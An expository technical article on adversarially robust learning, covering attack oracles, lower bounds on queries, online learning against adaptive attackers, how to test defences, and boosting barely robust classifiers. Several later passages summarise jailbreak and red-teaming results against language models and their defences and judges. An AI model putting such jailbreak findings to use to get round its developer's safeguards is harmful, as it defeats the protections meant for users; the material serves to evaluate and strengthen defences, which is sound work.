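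Next, RLUA has to find the inputs to boost on. As in the 2019 proof, versions that the same classifiers get wrong are interchangeable, so one version with each error pattern is enough. To find these versions, RLUA builds a trick classifier that correctly labels inputs whose error pattern it has already recorded and mislabels all others. Any permitted version with a new pattern is then a counterexample, so the oracle has to return one. RLUA records the new pattern and queries the oracle again until the oracle certifies that no counterexamples remain.

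The algorithm needs no more oracle calls after this point, because the collection already contains the classifier it needs in each round of boosting. It boosts on the extracted inputs and then reduces the number of classifiers in the vote, as in the 2019 paper. The number of examples is of order d·d*²·log²d*/ε, ignoring further logarithms.

The cost is in the first step. With 100 training examples and subsets of ten, there are about 17 trillion runs of CycleRobust. Montasser and colleagues reduce the damage by running RLUA only at a fixed error of one third and then boosting its output, this time with one weight per original example. The exponential part of the cost then no longer grows as ε shrinks, but it is still

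$$2^{O(d^2 d^{*2}\log^2 d^*)}\cdot L.$$

The trick classifier also requires more of the oracle. CycleRobust queries the oracle only on classifiers that the online learner returns, whereas RLUA queries it on an artificial classifier assembled from error patterns. The usual attacks on neural networks follow a gradient, which this classifier lacks. The 2021 paper leaves open how to implement such an oracle.

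The bagging result of August 2026 avoids the exponential number of oracle calls. CycleRobust returns a classifier with no training counterexamples, which makes it a robust empirical risk minimizer, so a learner can run it on random resamples instead of every subset. According to Montasser, the number of oracle calls falls to a polynomial in d and d*, multiplied by L. If 30 resamples of at most 99 examples were enough and L were 10, the learner would make at most about 33,000 calls.

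All of these bounds assume the realizable setting. For classes with no perfect classifier, the 2021 paper analyses a weighted vote that lowers the weight of every voter that a counterexample fools. The vote's robust risk is at most 2R* + ε, where R* is the lowest robust risk in the class. It needs on the order of (L log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, and the number of calls is at most about the square of that. The paper also has a method that reaches R* + ε, but it first runs CycleRobust on all 2^m subsets of the m training examples, about 10³⁰ runs when m = 100, to find the largest subset that a single classifier can protect.

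### Why the number of calls can't be much smaller

The lower bound uses an attacker whose options the learner can discover only by a kind of binary search. Suppose scores are whole numbers from 1 to 1,025, and there are only two messages, a legitimate one with score 1 and a spam message with score 1,025. The attacker has a secret cut-off, and can raise the legitimate message to any score up to the cut-off and lower the spam to any score above it.

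Only a classifier that splits the scores at exactly this cut-off withstands every attack. Any other classifier mislabels a permitted version of at least one message, so its robust risk is at least ½. There are 1,024 possible cut-offs. More data can't help, because the learner already has both messages and their frequencies.

When the learner asks about the legitimate message, the oracle returns the lowest permitted score that the classifier labels spam. If the classifier labels 300 spam and everything below it legitimate, the oracle returns 300 when the cut-off is at least 300 and otherwise certifies the classifier, so the learner finds out only whether the cut-off is below 300. Questions about the spam message work the same way in the opposite direction. Since each call has two possible answers, T calls can distinguish at most 2^T cut-offs, and 1,024 cut-offs take ten calls in the worst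 case.

Montasser and colleagues track how many cut-offs remain on average after each call, and their estimate gives half of this. If a class contains N thresholds, meaning N classifiers and N inputs that behave like those in the example, then any learner needs at least

$$\frac{\log_2(N-1)}{2}$$

calls for some perturbation set. For 1,025 thresholds, this is five. A class of thresholds has a Littlestone dimension of about log₂N, so for such classes the bound is of order L.

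For other classes, the known lower bound is far below what the algorithms use. A class of Littlestone dimension L is only guaranteed to contain about log₂L thresholds, so the general lower bound is of order log log L. If L is a million, this bound is just over two calls, while CycleRobust may have to process a million counterexamples. The 2021 paper left open whether every class requires a number of calls proportional to L or whether some other measure of complexity determines the number.

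The gap doesn't affect which classes are learnable. If L is infinite, the class contains arbitrarily many thresholds, and no fixed number of calls is enough for every perturbation set. Montasser concludes that a class is robustly learnable with a perfect attack oracle if and only if it is online learnable, that is, if L is finite. When the learner knows the perturbation set, a finite VC dimension is enough. Thresholds on a continuous scale and linear classifiers with real-valued inputs are therefore learnable when the learner knows the attacker's options, but not when it has only the oracle.

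In practice, if scores are stored in 64 bits, binary search finds a single threshold after about 64 counterexamples, because there are at most 2⁶⁴ possible scores.

### What extra structure buys

Limited precision also helps with linear classifiers, which label an input by whether a weighted sum of its features is positive. In 2020, Montasser, Goel, Diakonikolas and Srebro gave an efficient algorithm for learning them, based on the ellipsoid method. The method keeps an ellipsoid that contains every weight vector still possible and proposes the one at its centre. A counterexample rules out all the vectors on one side of a plane through the centre, and the method encloses the rest in a smaller ellipsoid. The number of oracle calls depends on the numbers' bit precision. The algorithm works in the realizable setting for a broad range of perturbation sets, but it needs a separation oracle, which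 typically takes a point outside a set and returns a plane separating the point from the set.

Another option is to assume that the learner knows something about the attacker. *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets* (Lechner, Pathak and Urner, 2023) studies a learner that knows a family of possible perturbation sets but not which one the attacker uses. The easiest case is a family ordered by size, such as all scores within a distance r of the original, with r unknown. In this case, a finite VC dimension is enough for robust learning in the realizable setting, and the learner needs no oracle.

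The learner can prepare for the strongest attacker that some classifier in the class could withstand on the training data. In the filter example, the highest legitimate score is 3.9 and the lowest spam score is 6.1. A threshold of 5.0 withstands any attacker that moves scores by less than 1.1, and no threshold withstands one that moves them by more. If the true attacker leaves any threshold robust on these messages, 5.0 is robust too. This also works for continuous scores, for which L is infinite. The paper's bound on the number of examples is of order d·2^d·log(1/δ)/ε.

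Without the realizability assumption, examples alone no longer suffice, even for some ordered families and classes of VC dimension 1. A learner with a perfect attack oracle can still succeed. It can order the subsets of the training data by the strongest attacker that a classifier could withstand on each, then use the oracle in a binary search for the relevant ones. This takes at most on the order of m² oracle calls, although finding the subsets may take exponential time.

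A developer may also be unsure how to measure the size of a change. Given k ordered families, Lechner and colleagues learn one classifier for each family and use the oracle to choose among them. For example, four distance measures would give four classifiers. Four classifiers have a Littlestone dimension of at most 2, so choosing among them takes few counterexamples, however complex the original class was. This result assumes the realizable setting.

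Knowing that the attacker's options belong to a certain family doesn't help if the family is too rich. Suppose legitimate messages score 2 and spam scores 8, and the attacker can raise legitimate scores by up to a and lower spam scores by up to b. The learner knows only that a + b = 6. The two ranges then fill the gap between 2 and 8, and the only robust threshold is where they meet, at 2 + a. This can be any real number in the gap, so no finite number of calls to the attacker is sure to find it.

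The learner can avoid the problem if it is allowed to abstain on altered inputs. It labels scores of 2 or below as legitimate and scores of 8 or above as spam, and abstains on scores in between. This filter never gives an altered message the wrong label and needs no oracle. Somebody still has to deal with the messages it abstains on, and abstaining on an unaltered message counts as an error.

### Counterexamples with their own labels

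The results so far assume that an altered message keeps its original label. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) assumes instead that every input has a correct label, which may change as the attacker alters the message. For example, an advertisement may become a legitimate message once the sender has deleted everything that made it an advertisement. A counterexample is then an input near x that the classifier labels incorrectly. The paper's oracle answers local equivalence queries. Given a classifier and a training example, it returns a counterexample within a certain distance of that example or confirms that there is none.

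A local membership query is weaker because it returns only the correct label of one input near a training example. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) compares the two on singletons, classifiers that label exactly one input positive. With 20 yes-or-no features, a learner that checks the 1,048,576 possible inputs one at a time may take a long time to find the positive one. If the learner instead proposes that every input is negative, a single equivalence query returns the positive input, if it is close enough to the training example. Local equivalence queries make singletons robustly learnable for any distribution of the data, but local membership queries do not, at any distance. The two kinds of query are equally powerful for parities, classifiers that depend on whether the number of certain features is odd or even.

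With local equivalence queries, Gourdeau and colleagues obtain a general bound of m·L queries by the same reasoning as for CycleRobust. They prove a much smaller bound for conjunctions, which are rules such as "spam if it has a link and the sender is unknown". Their learner starts with every possible condition, including contradictory ones, and deletes those that a counterexample shows to be unnecessary. Each deletion brings the rule closer to the correct one, so once the oracle has confirmed the rule on an example, later deletions can't make it wrong there. The learner therefore never has to recheck an example and needs at most m + 2n queries for n features. With 20 features and ε = δ = 0.05, about 500 examples and 540 queries are enough.

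The same shortcut works for the OR filter, even though altered messages keep their labels there. Deleting a feature can only unblock messages, and no deletion lets spam through, so an example that has passed once will always pass. CycleRobust could query the oracle about each message until that message passes and then move on. It would need about 1,290 calls instead of nearly 27,000.

These guarantees hold only if the oracle can search as far from each example as the attacker can go. If it can change even one feature fewer, conjunctions are no longer robustly learnable for every distribution of the data. Suppose the attacker can change three features, the oracle can change two, and no training message has any of the features. One rule marks a message as spam if it has the first three features, and another requires the first four. Both rules label everything within two changes of a training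 message as legitimate, so the learner can't tell which is correct, however many queries it makes. But the rules disagree on the message an attacker creates by adding the first three features. If the two rules are equally likely to be correct, the expected robust risk is at least ½, whatever the learner does.

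## What is guaranteed when the attacker is imperfect or keeps adapting?

A classifier that continues to learn after release can limit the total number of successful attacks, even if the attacker keeps changing methods. If it stops learning at release, it has a guarantee only against the attack program used in training, and a better program may defeat it on a large share of inputs. Montasser and colleagues proved both results in 2021. The results matter because real attack programs, unlike a perfect oracle, can miss counterexamples.

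### A limit on successful attacks after release

Suppose the owner of a spam filter notices every successful attack, gives the altered message its true label and passes it to an online learner, which updates the filter before the next attack. If the learner's mistake bound is M, at most M attacks can ever succeed.

To prove the bound, let h* be a classifier in the class with zero robust risk. In the t-th successful attack, the attacker turns an example (x_t, y_t) into an input z_t in U(x_t) that the current filter mislabels. Since h* withstands every permitted change, h*(z_t) = y_t. The learner therefore mislabels every input in the sequence z₁, z₂, …, all of which h* labels correctly. An online learner makes at most M mistakes on any sequence that h* labels correctly, so there are at most M successful attacks.

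This argument doesn't depend on how the attacker finds z_t. The attacker can be a program or a person, and its strength can change over time. The learner doesn't need an attack program or a description of the perturbation set. With 1,024 candidate thresholds, at most ten attacks succeed, and with the 20-feature OR filter, at most 20 succeed.

The bound limits the number of successes, but not when they come or how much damage each one does. If M = 10, an attacker who has succeeded seven times may wait a year for the eighth. The owner can also use the bound as a check, because an eleventh success would mean that one of the theorem's conditions is false.

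No learner can do much better for thresholds. Montasser and colleagues prove this by reusing the secret cut-off from their lower bound on oracle calls. The same lower bound applies to the number of successful attacks, even if the learner knows the exact distribution of unaltered messages. They leave open whether more unaltered data would help for other classes.

### How the conditions fail in practice

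The bound requires a robust classifier in the class, a true label after each successful attack, and an update before the next attack.

If no robust classifier exists, the number of successful attacks has no limit. For example, an attacker might be able to turn a legitimate message and a spam message into the same text. Any label the filter gives that text is wrong for one of the two messages, so the attacker can keep sending it as a version of whichever message the filter currently gets wrong. Nobody knows whether a neural network exists that is robust on every photograph, but training hasn't found one. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR10 network and succeeded on 36.82 percent of the ordinary images it had classified correctly.

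True labels are hard to get because spammers don't announce their successes. The owner can't learn from unreported attacks, so the same message can get through indefinitely. A wrong label is worse because it can eliminate the classifier the learner is looking for. Suppose the only robust threshold is 5, and someone marks an altered legitimate message with score 4.5 as spam. The learner then discards every threshold from 4.5 upwards, including 5, and the bound no longer holds.

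Developers of language models often use another model to judge whether an answer breaks the rules. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Attacker Moves Second* that these judges are unreliable because they can be fooled in the same way as the models they judge. The researchers checked every successful attack in their study by hand.

If up to k attacks arrive between updates, the bound on successful attacks rises from M to kM. Each interval that contains a success gives the learner at least one mistake to learn from, so there are at most M such intervals. For example, a spammer who sends 100,000 copies of a message each night could succeed a million times against a filter with M = 10 that updates every morning.

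Sometimes the update doesn't come at all. In *Security Stress Test* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to provide help its developer meant it to refuse. The jailbreak was already public and had been developed for the model's predecessor, yet it worked unchanged on the new version.

### The fewest mistakes any learner can guarantee

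In the 2021 setting, the learner sees only the altered input and its label. *Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) gives the learner more information and determines exactly how many mistakes are then unavoidable. In each round, the attacker shows an altered input z, the learner predicts its label, and the attacker then reveals the original x and its true label. The learner knows the perturbation sets, so it can discard every classifier that mislabels any permitted version of x, even if that classifier was right on z. The attacker may choose any originals, as long as at least one classifier in the class correctly labels every permitted version of all of them.

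The answer is L_U, a variant of the Littlestone dimension. A Littlestone tree has one input at each branching point, whereas Ashkezari's tree has two original inputs, x⁰ and x¹, whose perturbation sets overlap. One branch means the original was x⁰, with label 0, and the other means it was x¹, with label 1. For every path through the tree, some classifier in the class must correctly label every permitted perturbation of the originals along that path. L_U is the depth of the deepest such tree.

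An attacker can force L_U mistakes by following this tree from the top. At each branching point, the attacker shows an input that could have come from either original, waits for the prediction, and then reveals the original whose label is the opposite of the one predicted.

The argument that L_U mistakes are also enough uses an easier game, in which the learner sees both originals and has to pick the true one. For each original, the learner finds the surviving classifiers that are right on all of its permitted versions. It picks the original whose group of classifiers has the larger dimension. As in Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm, each mistake lowers the dimension of the survivors by at least one, because otherwise the trees of the two groups would combine under the new pair into a tree deeper than the survivors' dimension allows.

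In the full game, many originals could have produced z. The learner uses the rule from the easier game to compare every possible original labelled 0 with every possible original labelled 1. If one original wins all its comparisons, the learner predicts its label. When the prediction is wrong, the true original must have lost at least one comparison. That loss is a mistake in the easier game, where there can be at most L_U mistakes.

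L_U is never larger than the Littlestone dimension L, because replacing each pair with an input from the overlap gives an ordinary Littlestone tree. How much smaller it is depends on the attacker. For thresholds on a continuous scale from 0 to 1,024, L is infinite. If the attacker can change only the digits after the decimal point, a robust classifier must give the same label to, for example, all scores from 5 up to just below 6. Only the whole-number part of a score then matters, and L_U is 10.

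If the attacker can instead move any score by up to 1, L_U is infinite again. The attacker can show a score c and then reveal either a legitimate message with score c − 1 or a spam message with score c + 1. The learner finds out only whether the threshold is below c, and the attacker can repeat this forever. Knowing the perturbation sets makes thresholds learnable from random examples, but it doesn't help against an attacker who also chooses the original messages.

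If no classifier in the class is perfect, the number of mistakes keeps growing. For this case, Ashkezari bounds the expected regret, which is the number of mistakes beyond the number of rounds on which the best classifier in the class can be fooled. Over T rounds, the regret is at most on the order of √(T·L_U·log T). With L_U = 10 and the constant left out, the bound is about 960 extra mistakes in 10,000 rounds and 11,800 in a million. The bound grows without limit as rounds are added, but it falls from about 10 percent of rounds to about 1 percent.

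The learner can also handle a short list of possible perturbation sets. It runs one copy of the algorithm for each set on the list, follows the majority and drops the copies that err. When none are left, it brings them all back and starts another phase. Ashkezari gives a bound of (L_U + 1)·log|G| mistakes for a list G, where L_U is the dimension for the true set. This bound can't be quite right, because it is zero for a list with one entry. If we also count the mistake that removes the last copy in each phase, the learner makes at most 54 mistakes with 16 possible sets and a dimension of 10.

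A real spammer doesn't reveal the original message, and Ashkezari leaves open whether the learner needs it. The 2021 bound still holds for a learner that sees only altered inputs and their true labels, but with L in place of L_U.

### Training against one fixed attacker

A developer who can't update the classifier after release has to rely on an attack program during training. If the program is A, the error under A is

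$$\mathrm{err}_A(h)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,h\big(A(h,(x,y))\big)\neq y\,\right].$$

This risk counts errors only on the inputs that A returns. Robust risk also counts examples where A misses a counterexample, so it is at least as large.

Montasser and colleagues keep the error under A small by using the same stopping rule as for a perfect oracle, which accepts the first classifier to survive enough attacks in a row. The guarantee carries over because A never changes, so a given classifier has the same chance of failing on each new random example. A long run without failures is therefore evidence of a low error under A. The number of examples needed is of the same order as with a perfect oracle.

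The theorem as stated requires only that some classifier in the class withstands the attacker A. The proof also requires that classifier to classify correctly the inputs that A produces against other classifiers. The proof assumes zero robust risk, which ensures this.

Even then, the guarantee doesn't cover a stronger attacker. In a variant of the threshold filter's data, half of the messages are spam, and all spam scores between 6.1 and 6.3. An attacker may lower a score by up to 1, but program A only tries changes of up to 0.5. The lowest score A can produce from a spam message is 5.6, so with a threshold of 5.4 the error under A is zero, and training stops. A program that uses the full range lowers every spam score to between 5.1 and 5.3, so all the spam gets through and the error is 50 percent. A threshold of 5.0 would have stopped both programs, but A never supplied a counterexample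 that would have moved the threshold that low.

Training a neural network can also make the attack program A less effective, because A's strength depends on the classifier it attacks. The network's error under A can fall either because the network labels the altered inputs correctly or because counterexamples become harder for A to find. In the second case, the counterexamples still exist, and another program could find them.

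### Defences that failed against adapted attacks

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven gave gradient-based attacks no useful direction to follow. The developers of all nine had argued that their defences would withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Attacks adapted to each defence defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

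One of the six defenses had used a counterexample loop. Its developers encoded each pixel value as a row of ones and zeros and trained the network against an attack built for that encoding. Accuracy on CIFAR10 was 80 percent under this attack but 30 percent under the adapted attack, well below the roughly 50 percent that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. Counterexamples made for a different network had already reduced accuracy to 67 percent. This was a warning that the developers' attack was too weak, because an attack on the network itself should reduce accuracy at least as much.

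The two defences that held up were the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and a variant of it. Training on counterexamples can therefore produce robustness to later attacks, if the attack used in training is strong enough.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes how researchers broke ten methods of detecting altered inputs, and later broke thirteen defences published between 2018 and 2020. It concludes that no current defence satisfactorily combines provable guarantees, large scale and practical robustness.

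Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences for language models in October 2025. Original evaluations of most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. For one defence, which its developers had trained on a prepared collection of attacks, the attack success rate rose from 2 percent on a fixed benchmark to 96 percent under adapted attacks. Against another, an attack that made no use of how the defence worked succeeded in 76 percent of cases, rising to 95 percent once it was adapted to the defence's design.

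Keeping a defence secret may not help much. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that an attack developed on a public defence can also work on private ones of the same type, even when the attacker has no access to them.

### Testing the final classifier

A meaningful test must begin after training ends. The developer freezes the classifier and gives it to people who did not help write the training attack. They adapt an attack to this classifier, practise on examples set aside for that, and then run the finished attack on new random examples. Athalye and colleagues compare this last step to using test data. If the developer repairs the classifier afterwards, the result no longer applies, and testing the repaired version requires a newly adapted attack and new examples.

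The testers also need to check that their attack works. With no limit on the changes, it should succeed every time, since it could replace the image entirely. Random guessing shouldn't find counterexamples that the attack misses. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) adds that an adapted attack should nearly always do much better than one that ignores the defence, and treats similar results as a warning sign.

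Testing with several different attacks is better than testing with one, if an example counts as a failure whenever any of the attacks succeeds. Two attacks that each fool the classifier on 30 percent of examples may together fool it on 60 percent. Testers should also include human attackers. On a selection of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, an automated search succeeded in 69 percent of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in every case.

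The testers should fix the search budget in advance and report it with the result. Scionis, Melis and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) that high accuracy under attack may mean a strong defence or a weak attack. They compared their own combinations of attacks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on 13 image classifiers. When the sum of all pixel changes was limited, their combination did at least as well as AutoAttack on eight classifiers with 4,000 queries per image, and on all 13 with 12,000.

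For language models, the attacker's budget can be measured in dollars. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that attacks costing less than $300 broke two of four leading models. The other two, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, withstood everything the testers tried, and the testers found no universal jailbreak for them below an estimated $14,000. A more expensive one may still exist. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by December 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, although one model took 40 times as much expert effort as another released six months apart from it.

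The number of failed attacks needed before stopping follows from the survivor rule. For an error of at most 1 percent under the attack, 95 percent confidence and a mistake bound of 10, it is

$$\frac1\varepsilon\ln\frac M\delta=\frac{1}{0.01}\ln\frac{10}{0.05}\approx 530$$

failed attacks in a row. The learner can go through 11 classifiers, counting the initial one, and allowing for all of them raises the number to 537. If the developer has finished training and tests only one classifier on new examples, about 300 failures in a row are enough.

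Nobody has a useful mistake bound for large neural networks, but the developer can still require each new version to survive more attacks than the last. Suppose a version is accepted only if it survives (1/ε)·ln(k(k + 1)/δ) attacks in a row, where k is the version number. Then the chances of accepting a version that the attacker beats more than a fraction ε of the time add up to at most δ, however many versions there are. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first version has to survive 369 attacks and the tenth 770.

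These numbers assume independent random examples. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection of attacks on language models may be mostly one attack repeated. If 530 test messages are variants of the same ten, they may provide little more evidence than ten tests. If ten attacks on a single classifier all fail, we can be 95 percent confident only that its error is below 26 percent.

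Testing on random examples also measures average robustness, but a spammer can choose which message to alter. Jung and Szyller looked for weak points by giving wrong labels to 1 percent of the training images, chosen because small changes seemed likely to alter their classification. When the network had learned the wrong label, a small change to the image restored the true label in 91.10 percent of cases. Wrong labels may be easier to overturn than right ones, so this figure doesn't show how often a small change would make the network misclassify a correctly labelled image near a decision boundary.

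The confidence bound limits the error under the test attack, not the robust risk. If the attack finds counterexamples for at least a fraction p of the examples that have them, the robust risk is at most the measured error divided by p. If p is one half, an error of 1 percent means a robust risk of at most 2 percent. For neural networks, p is generally unknown and can be very small. In the case where a fixed benchmark succeeded 2 percent of the time and an adapted attack 96 percent, the benchmark's p was at most about 0.02. With a p that low, the robust risk could be 48 percent when the measured error is 1 percent.

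## Can a learner that is robust on only a small share of examples be boosted?

Boosting can work even if the learner's classifiers resist attack on only 10 percent of examples. But the classifiers must be accurate on ordinary inputs, and on that 10 percent they must withstand changes about twice as large as the attacker can make. Blum and colleagues proved this with an algorithm called β-RoBoost, where β is the share of examples on which the learner is robust. With β at 10 percent, 30 calls to the learner reduce the robust risk to 10 percent.

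A majority vote can't boost a learner that is robust on only a small share of examples. Suppose every classifier is robust on 10 percent of the examples, and on any other example the attacker has one altered input that fools all the vulnerable classifiers at once. The vote then protects an example only if more than half of the classifiers are robust on it. On average only a tenth of them are, so fewer than 20 percent of the examples can have such a majority. If each classifier is robust on a share β of the examples, the limit is 2β, however many classifiers vote and however the booster weights them. In *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) give a case where three classifiers are each robust on 50 of 100 examples. The vote protects 75 examples, and two of the three classifiers are robust on each of them.

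### Classifiers that abstain

β-RoBoost replaces the vote with the cascade mentioned earlier. The abstaining version of a classifier h answers on an input z only if h gives the same label to every original that the attacker could have changed into z. Otherwise z passes to the next classifier.

Suppose the spam filter from earlier has a threshold of 5.8 and an attacker can move scores by up to 1. A score of 5.1 could have come from any original score between 4.1 and 6.1. The filter labels some of those legitimate and others spam, so the abstaining version gives no answer. It answers "legitimate" for scores up to 4.8 and "spam" for scores above 6.8.

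The table shows a cascade for the same four training messages as before. The two legitimate messages have scores 1.0 and 3.9, and the two spam messages have scores 6.1 and 9.0. A classifier covers a message if its abstaining version answers on every permitted version of that message.

| Round | Messages in training | Threshold | Answers "legitimate" | Answers "spam" | Newly covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
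| 1 | All four | 5.8 | up to 4.8 | above 6.8 | 1.0 and 9.0 |
| 2 | 3.9 and 6.1 | 6.0 | up to 5.0 | above 7.0 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 6.1 | 4.0 | up to 3.0 | above 5.0 | 6.1 |

The cascade labels every permitted version of all four messages correctly. If the spammer lowers the 6.1 message to 5.1, the first two classifiers abstain and the third labels it spam. A majority vote of the same three thresholds would let the message through, because the thresholds at 5.8 and 6.0 both label a score of 5.1 legitimate. A single threshold of 5 would also have worked, but this learner never returned it.

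The method works because an attacker can make the classifier abstain but can't change its answer. Suppose the attacker alters x to z. The classifier answers on z only if h gives the same label to every original that could have been altered to z. Since x is one of those originals, any answer must be h(x), so the classifier can be wrong on z only if h already mislabels x.

### The algorithm and the number of rounds

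Each round of β-RoBoost has three steps:

1. Draw random labelled examples and keep those that no earlier classifier covers, until there are enough to train on. The attacker can make each earlier classifier abstain on these examples, though perhaps with a different version for each classifier.
2. Train the learner on the examples kept.
3. Add the abstaining version of the new classifier to the end of the cascade.

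Whatever examples it receives, the learner must produce a classifier that, with high probability, covers at least a share β of them and mislabels at most a share ε′ of them in their unaltered form.

The first requirement determines the number of rounds. Every round leaves at most a share 1 − β of the remaining examples uncovered, so after T rounds the uncovered share is at most

$$(1-\beta)^T\;\le\;e^{-\beta T}.$$

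This is at most ε/2 once T reaches ln(2/ε)/β.

The second requirement limits the wrong answers. When the learner trains the classifier of round t, at most a share (1 − β)^(t−1) of the examples is still uncovered, and the classifier mislabels at most ε′ of those. It may do badly on the examples that an earlier classifier covers, but that does no harm, because the earlier classifier always answers first. Adding up the rounds gives

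$$\text{robust risk}\;\le\;\varepsilon'\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1-\beta)^{t-1}+(1-\beta)^T\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon'}{\beta}+(1-\beta)^T.$$

With ε′ = βε/2, each of the two terms is at most ε/2.

For β = ε = 0.1, the formula gives 30 rounds and allows an ordinary error of 0.5 percent in each. About 4.2 percent of examples remain uncovered after the last round, and wrong answers add at most 4.8 points, for a total of 9.0 percent. The number of rounds grows with 1/β, so a learner that covers only 1 percent needs about 300. AdaBoost's bound grows faster as the learner gets weaker, with the inverse square of the edge.

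### Why the learner needs twice the attacker's reach

A classifier covers x only if it gives the same label to x and to every other original that shares a permitted version with x. If the attacker can move inputs by up to γ, two originals share a version when they lie within 2γ of each other, so the classifier has to be constant on a ball of radius 2γ around x. In the table, the threshold of 5.8 withstands every attack on the 3.9 message but doesn't cover it, because originals with scores 3.9 and 5.9 could both become 4.9, and the threshold labels them differently.

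No successful method can avoid this requirement, though it looks strict. Blum and colleagues show how to convert any learner with low robust risk into one that meets the doubled requirement on nearly half of the examples. The conversion enlarges the region to which a robust classifier assigns one of the labels. With a threshold of 5, the filter robustly labels scores up to 4 as legitimate. Extending that label to everything within 2 of those scores moves the threshold to 6. Every legitimate message with a score up to 4 now has a margin of 2, and the filter still labels spam above 6 correctly. Enlarging the "spam" region instead moves the threshold to 4. These are the thresholds from the second and third rounds of the table.

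The enlarged region can't include an example that the original classifier robustly gave the other label. If it did, that example would share a perturbed version with an example robustly given the region's label, and the classifier would have had to give that version both labels. New mistakes can therefore occur only on examples where the original classifier was open to attack. If its robust risk was ε, the published bound on the new ordinary error is 2ε. The converter picks the more common label among the robustly labelled examples, so β is at least (1 − ε)/2. With k labels, β is at least (1 − ε)/k, or roughly 10 percent for the ten classes of CIFAR10.

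Robustness at the attacker's actual reach isn't enough for boosting when β is one half or less. The counterexample uses infinitely many pairs of messages, each made up of a legitimate message and a spam message that can be altered into the same text. The classifiers in the class all label the original messages correctly and differ only in how they label the shared texts. Only one original from each pair ever arrives, and it determines the correct label of the shared text.

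A learner that tosses a coin for every shared text makes no mistakes on ordinary messages and resists attack on half of them on average, without looking at any data. But if a pair is missing from the training set, the data don't show which of its two originals will arrive. No learner can therefore get its robust risk below one half in general, and boosting the coin-tossing learner can't supply the missing information. The doubled requirement reveals this problem, because a classifier that labels both originals of a pair correctly must give them different labels.

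The published proof shows only that the learner reaches one half on average over the coin tosses, while the definition of a barely robust learner requires this with high probability. A learner that also stores the pairs in its training data gets arbitrarily close to one half with high probability, so the obstacle remains for every β below one half.

A learner that is robust on more than half of the examples can be boosted even if it is robust only to the perturbations the attacker can actually make. α-Boost can treat it as an ordinary weak learner, counting each example that can be successfully attacked as an error.

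A factor of two also appears in work on detectors, which reject altered inputs instead of labelling them. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a detector robust to changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2, although running that classifier may take an impractical amount of computation. For 12 of the 14 published detectors Tramèr examined, the reported results would imply a classifier far more robust than any known at the time, which is a reason to suspect those results. The same suspicion should apply to any abstaining classifier that seems to make robustness easy.

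### Adding a second layer, or unlabelled data

The permitted ordinary error, βε/2, shrinks in proportion to the target robust risk, ε. To reach a robust risk of 0.1 percent with β at 10 percent, β-RoBoost needs a manageable 77 rounds, but the ordinary error in each round must be at most 0.005 percent.

Blum and colleagues relax this requirement by boosting twice, which takes many more calls to the learner. They run β-RoBoost only until the robust risk is at most one third, which takes ln(6)/β rounds. They then use this whole procedure as the weak learner for α-Boost, so the final classifier is a majority vote of cascades. The learner now needs an ordinary error of β/6, whatever the target. If β is 10 percent, the required error is 1.7 percent and each cascade takes 18 rounds. With 1,000 training examples, α-Boost's bound is 333 rounds, so the total is about 6,000 calls, plus any repeats when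 a cascade fails to reach one third.

Another variant needs fewer labelled examples. Blum and colleagues train one classifier on a small labelled set, use it to label a large unlabelled collection, and run β-RoBoost on the result. The labelling classifier doesn't have to resist any attack, but its error on ordinary inputs must be at most βε/4, which is 0.25 percent for β = ε = 0.1. The learner must also tolerate the few wrong labels. In the bound on the final robust risk, the labelling error is divided by β because every round can add mistakes, so it contributes at most ε/4.

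### What stands in the way of using it

The abstaining classifier must verify that h is constant on every original that could have become z. For a linear classifier, this takes one comparison of the attacker's reach with the distance from z to the boundary. For ReLU networks, a common type of neural network, exact verification is NP-complete, as Mangal and colleagues note. Faster certification methods sometimes fail to certify that h is constant on these originals when it is. The classifier can then safely abstain, but this lowers β and so increases the number of rounds.

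Blum and colleagues answer that efficient robust learning is hard to imagine without efficient certification, since nobody could compute the robust loss on the training data. This is a fair point about methods with guarantees, but CycleRobust needs its certifying oracle only during training, while a cascade has to certify every input it receives after release, possibly with several classifiers.

Getting enough data is another obstacle, because examples that no classifier covers become rare. When only 5 percent of examples are still uncovered, finding one takes 20 draws on average. The bound on the total number of draws is 4T/ε times the number of examples the learner needs per round. For β = ε = 0.1 and 1,000 examples per round, that is 1.2 million draws.

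The algorithm stops early if it can't find enough uncovered examples. As printed, the pseudocode stops when a single example takes more than 4/ε draws, or 40 for ε = 0.1. With 10 percent of examples still uncovered, about one search in 70 takes more than 40 draws by chance, so a round that needs 1,000 examples would almost certainly stop too soon. Limiting the average over the round to 4/ε draws per example avoids the problem and agrees with the stated bound on the data.

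The accuracy requirement may be the hardest to meet. Even with the second layer, a learner that covers 1 percent of examples can mislabel at most 0.17 percent of ordinary ones, and it must stay that accurate on the difficult examples that remain in later rounds. Blum and colleagues leave open whether the required accuracy has to depend on β. For images, they suggest using adversarial training at twice the attacker's radius as the learner, but its ability to keep covering a fixed share of the leftover images would need to be tested.

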